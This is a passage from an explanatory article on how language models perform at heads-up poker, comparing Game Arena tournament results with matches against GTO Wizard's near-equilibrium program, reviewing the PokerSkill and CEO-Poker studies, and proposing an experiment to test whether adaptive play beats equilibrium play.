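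But raising frequencies alone don't explain the results. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini both raised with nearly every hand as the small blind, yet finished 141 big blinds per 100 hands apart. Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast also raised often, but one won and the other lost. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that much of the difference came from decisions after the first shared cards appeared.

Grok 4's result shows how much the ranking depends on which opponents are included. It came third in total winnings but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the most one-sided result in the tournament. GPT-5 mini accounted for 68% of the losing models' total losses, so winning heavily against it greatly helped a model's ranking. An elimination ranking would have removed GPT-5 mini first, which would also have removed Grok 4's most one-sided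 pairing.

### Did the models adapt?

Game Arena gave the models everything they needed to model their opponents, but its published results don't show whether they did. A model could have won by learning each opponent's habits or by playing better poker from the first hand. Every model had the record of earlier hands throughout, so there is no equivalent of AlphaExploitem's test with the history hidden.

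The frequencies in the table also don't show whether Grok 4 adapted to its opponents, because they are averages over all nine. Its 57% re-raise rate could have come from playing the same aggressive style against everybody, or from re-raising far more often against players who folded too much.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues have released the complete hand records, so other researchers could look for signs of learning by comparing the first 20 hands of each block with the last 20. If only one model is adapting, its win rate should rise within the block, but if both adapt equally well, their gains may cancel out and leave no visible trend. Hiding the record from one model would be a cleaner test.

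Revealing folded hands also makes the opponent's habits much easier to learn than in ordinary poker, so even a model that adapted well under these conditions might struggle when folded hands stay hidden.

The tournament included no equilibrium player, so we can't compare GPT-5.2's win rate of 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands with that of equilibrium play. A near-equilibrium program might have won more from this field, given how poorly some of the models played. It might also have won less than GPT-5.2 overall while beating it head to head, as Steady does with Hunter.

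### The same models against near-equilibrium play

Provost and colleagues' benchmark supplies part of the missing comparison. Three of the Game Arena models also played against GTO Wizard's program, and their ranking there was completely different from their ranking in Game Arena.

| Model | Game Arena | Against GTO Wizard's program |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.1 | −60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6 | −22.3 |
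| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | −30.1 |

Grok 4 did best of the three in Game Arena and worst in GTO Wizard's matches, where it lost nearly as much as a program that always folds, which lost 65. The standard errors in the second column run from about 4 to 8, so luck is unlikely to explain Grok 4's fall. The conditions differed, as GTO Wizard's matches used stacks of 200 big blinds instead of 100 and gave the models no record of earlier hands. Even so, the reversal fits Grok 4's results in Game Arena, where its very aggressive style won huge amounts from one weak opponent and less reliably from the others.

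None of the models came close to breaking even against the near-equilibrium program. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands, while GPT-4, released less than three years earlier, lost 136. Some errors were basic. GPT-5.3 misread whether its two cards were of the same suit in about 2% of hands, and GPT-4 once concluded that the shared cards contained five fives.

Crude programs did even worse. One that always called lost 241, one that chose each action with equal probability lost 285, and one that always went all-in lost 381. Equilibrium-style play profits from blunders of that size without any opponent model. Against the program that always folds, it won 65 big blinds per 100 hands out of a possible 75.

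Provost and colleagues note that this benchmark misses one kind of mistake. Their program doesn't adapt, so it can't punish a player for mixing sound actions in the wrong proportions. The language models seemed to reason about one hand at a time and randomised very little, so the researchers expect an opponent who studied them to win considerably more.

Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, reduced these losses without further training. Before each decision, ordinary computer code classifies the situation, selects the relevant advice from a library that poker experts wrote, and estimates how much more betting the hand is strong enough for. The language model then chooses from a short list of reasonable actions. With this help, GPT-5.5's loss to GTO Wizard's program fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 20.4 to 8.0.

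The expert rules alone, with code that always took the first action on the list, lost 13.2, the same as GPT-5.5 alone, so the combination did better than either part. The results are evidence that a language model can move closer to sound play. They do not show whether it can exploit an opponent, because PokerSkill keeps no memory from one hand to the next and played only against GTO Wizard's program.

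All these figures date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to how well newer models play. But the difference between the two kinds of test doesn't depend on which models take part.

### Testing both kinds of opponent

*CEO-Poker* (Li, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, comes closest to the right design. Its system gets one recommendation from a cautious player and another from an exploitative one. It estimates the opponent's weakness and its own confidence in that estimate, each from 0 to 1, and multiplies the two to set the weight of the exploitative recommendation. If the weakness is 0.8 and the confidence is 0.5, the system follows the exploitative recommendation 40% of the time.

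Li tested this system against Slumbot and against several fixed, heavily biased programs, with 1,000 hands per opponent. Li reports that it lost slightly to Slumbot but won far more from the biased programs than Slumbot did. Those winnings can't be right, because they include an average of 1,577 chips per hand from a program that folds to every real bet. With blinds of 50 and 100 chips, that program can't lose more than 100 in a hand. A match of 1,000 hands is also too short to measure the result against Slumbot with any precision.

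A decisive experiment would keep Li's mix of opponents and fix the measurements. It would compare three versions of one strong no-limit program. The first would play its near-equilibrium strategy against everyone, the second would play a best response to its model of the opponent, and the third would limit how far it deviates from near-equilibrium play. All three would use the same search method and computing power, so any difference in results would come from how they treat the opponent.

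Each version would then play the same deals against four groups:

- A near-equilibrium program, to measure the cost of seeing habits that aren't there.
- Opponents with fixed biases, some mild and some severe, that none of the versions had met in training.
- Opponents that adapt, including some that fake a habit and then abandon it.
- People, playing for enough money to care about the result.

Cards would stay hidden after a fold, as in a normal game. The researchers would clear the programs' memory between matches and vary the length from 100 to 10,000 hands, to find out how many hands it takes for the opponent model's gains to outweigh its losses. They would also repeat some matches with the record of earlier hands hidden from the adaptive versions, to separate the effect of learning about a particular opponent from the effect of prior assumptions about opponents in general.

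With luck adjustment, about 14,000 hands per version would bring the 95% margin of error on the difference between two versions down to 5 big blinds per 100 hands, if the scores varied as little as GPT-5.3's did against GTO Wizard's program. A program can play that many hands quickly, but people can't, so the human matches would need many players and could probably detect only larger differences.

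The results should appear separately for each group, because a single total would again depend on the mix of opponents. If the adaptive version earns 20 big blinds per 100 hands more than equilibrium play against biased opponents and 5 less against strong ones, it would win more overall than equilibrium play in any field where more than one opponent in five is biased. If the gain were 5 and the loss 20, more than four in five opponents would have to be biased.
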